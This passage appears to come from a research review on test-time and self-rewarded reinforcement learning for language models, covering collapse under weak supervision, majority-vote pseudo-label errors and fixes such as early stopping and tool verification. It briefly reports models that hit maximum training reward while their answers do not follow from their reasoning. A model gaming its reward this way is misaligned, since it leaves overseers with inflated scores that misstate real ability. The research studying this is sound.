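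Rahman and colleagues found that a model's behaviour before training helps predict whether it will benefit from weak supervision, such as scarce data, noisy labels or rewards based on its own outputs. Models whose written steps logically supported their answers tended to keep improving. Others quickly reached the maximum reward on the training questions but gained little elsewhere, even though their outputs were more varied. Varied chains were therefore not enough if the answers did not follow from them.

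Outside information can prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking the model regularly on a small set of questions with known answers and stopping when its accuracy peaks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before they count, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain votes with every round.

More sampling cannot replace such checks. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chance errors in majority labels, which more samples reduce, from errors that arise because the model's most probable answer is wrong. In general, no one can detect the second kind of error from the votes alone.
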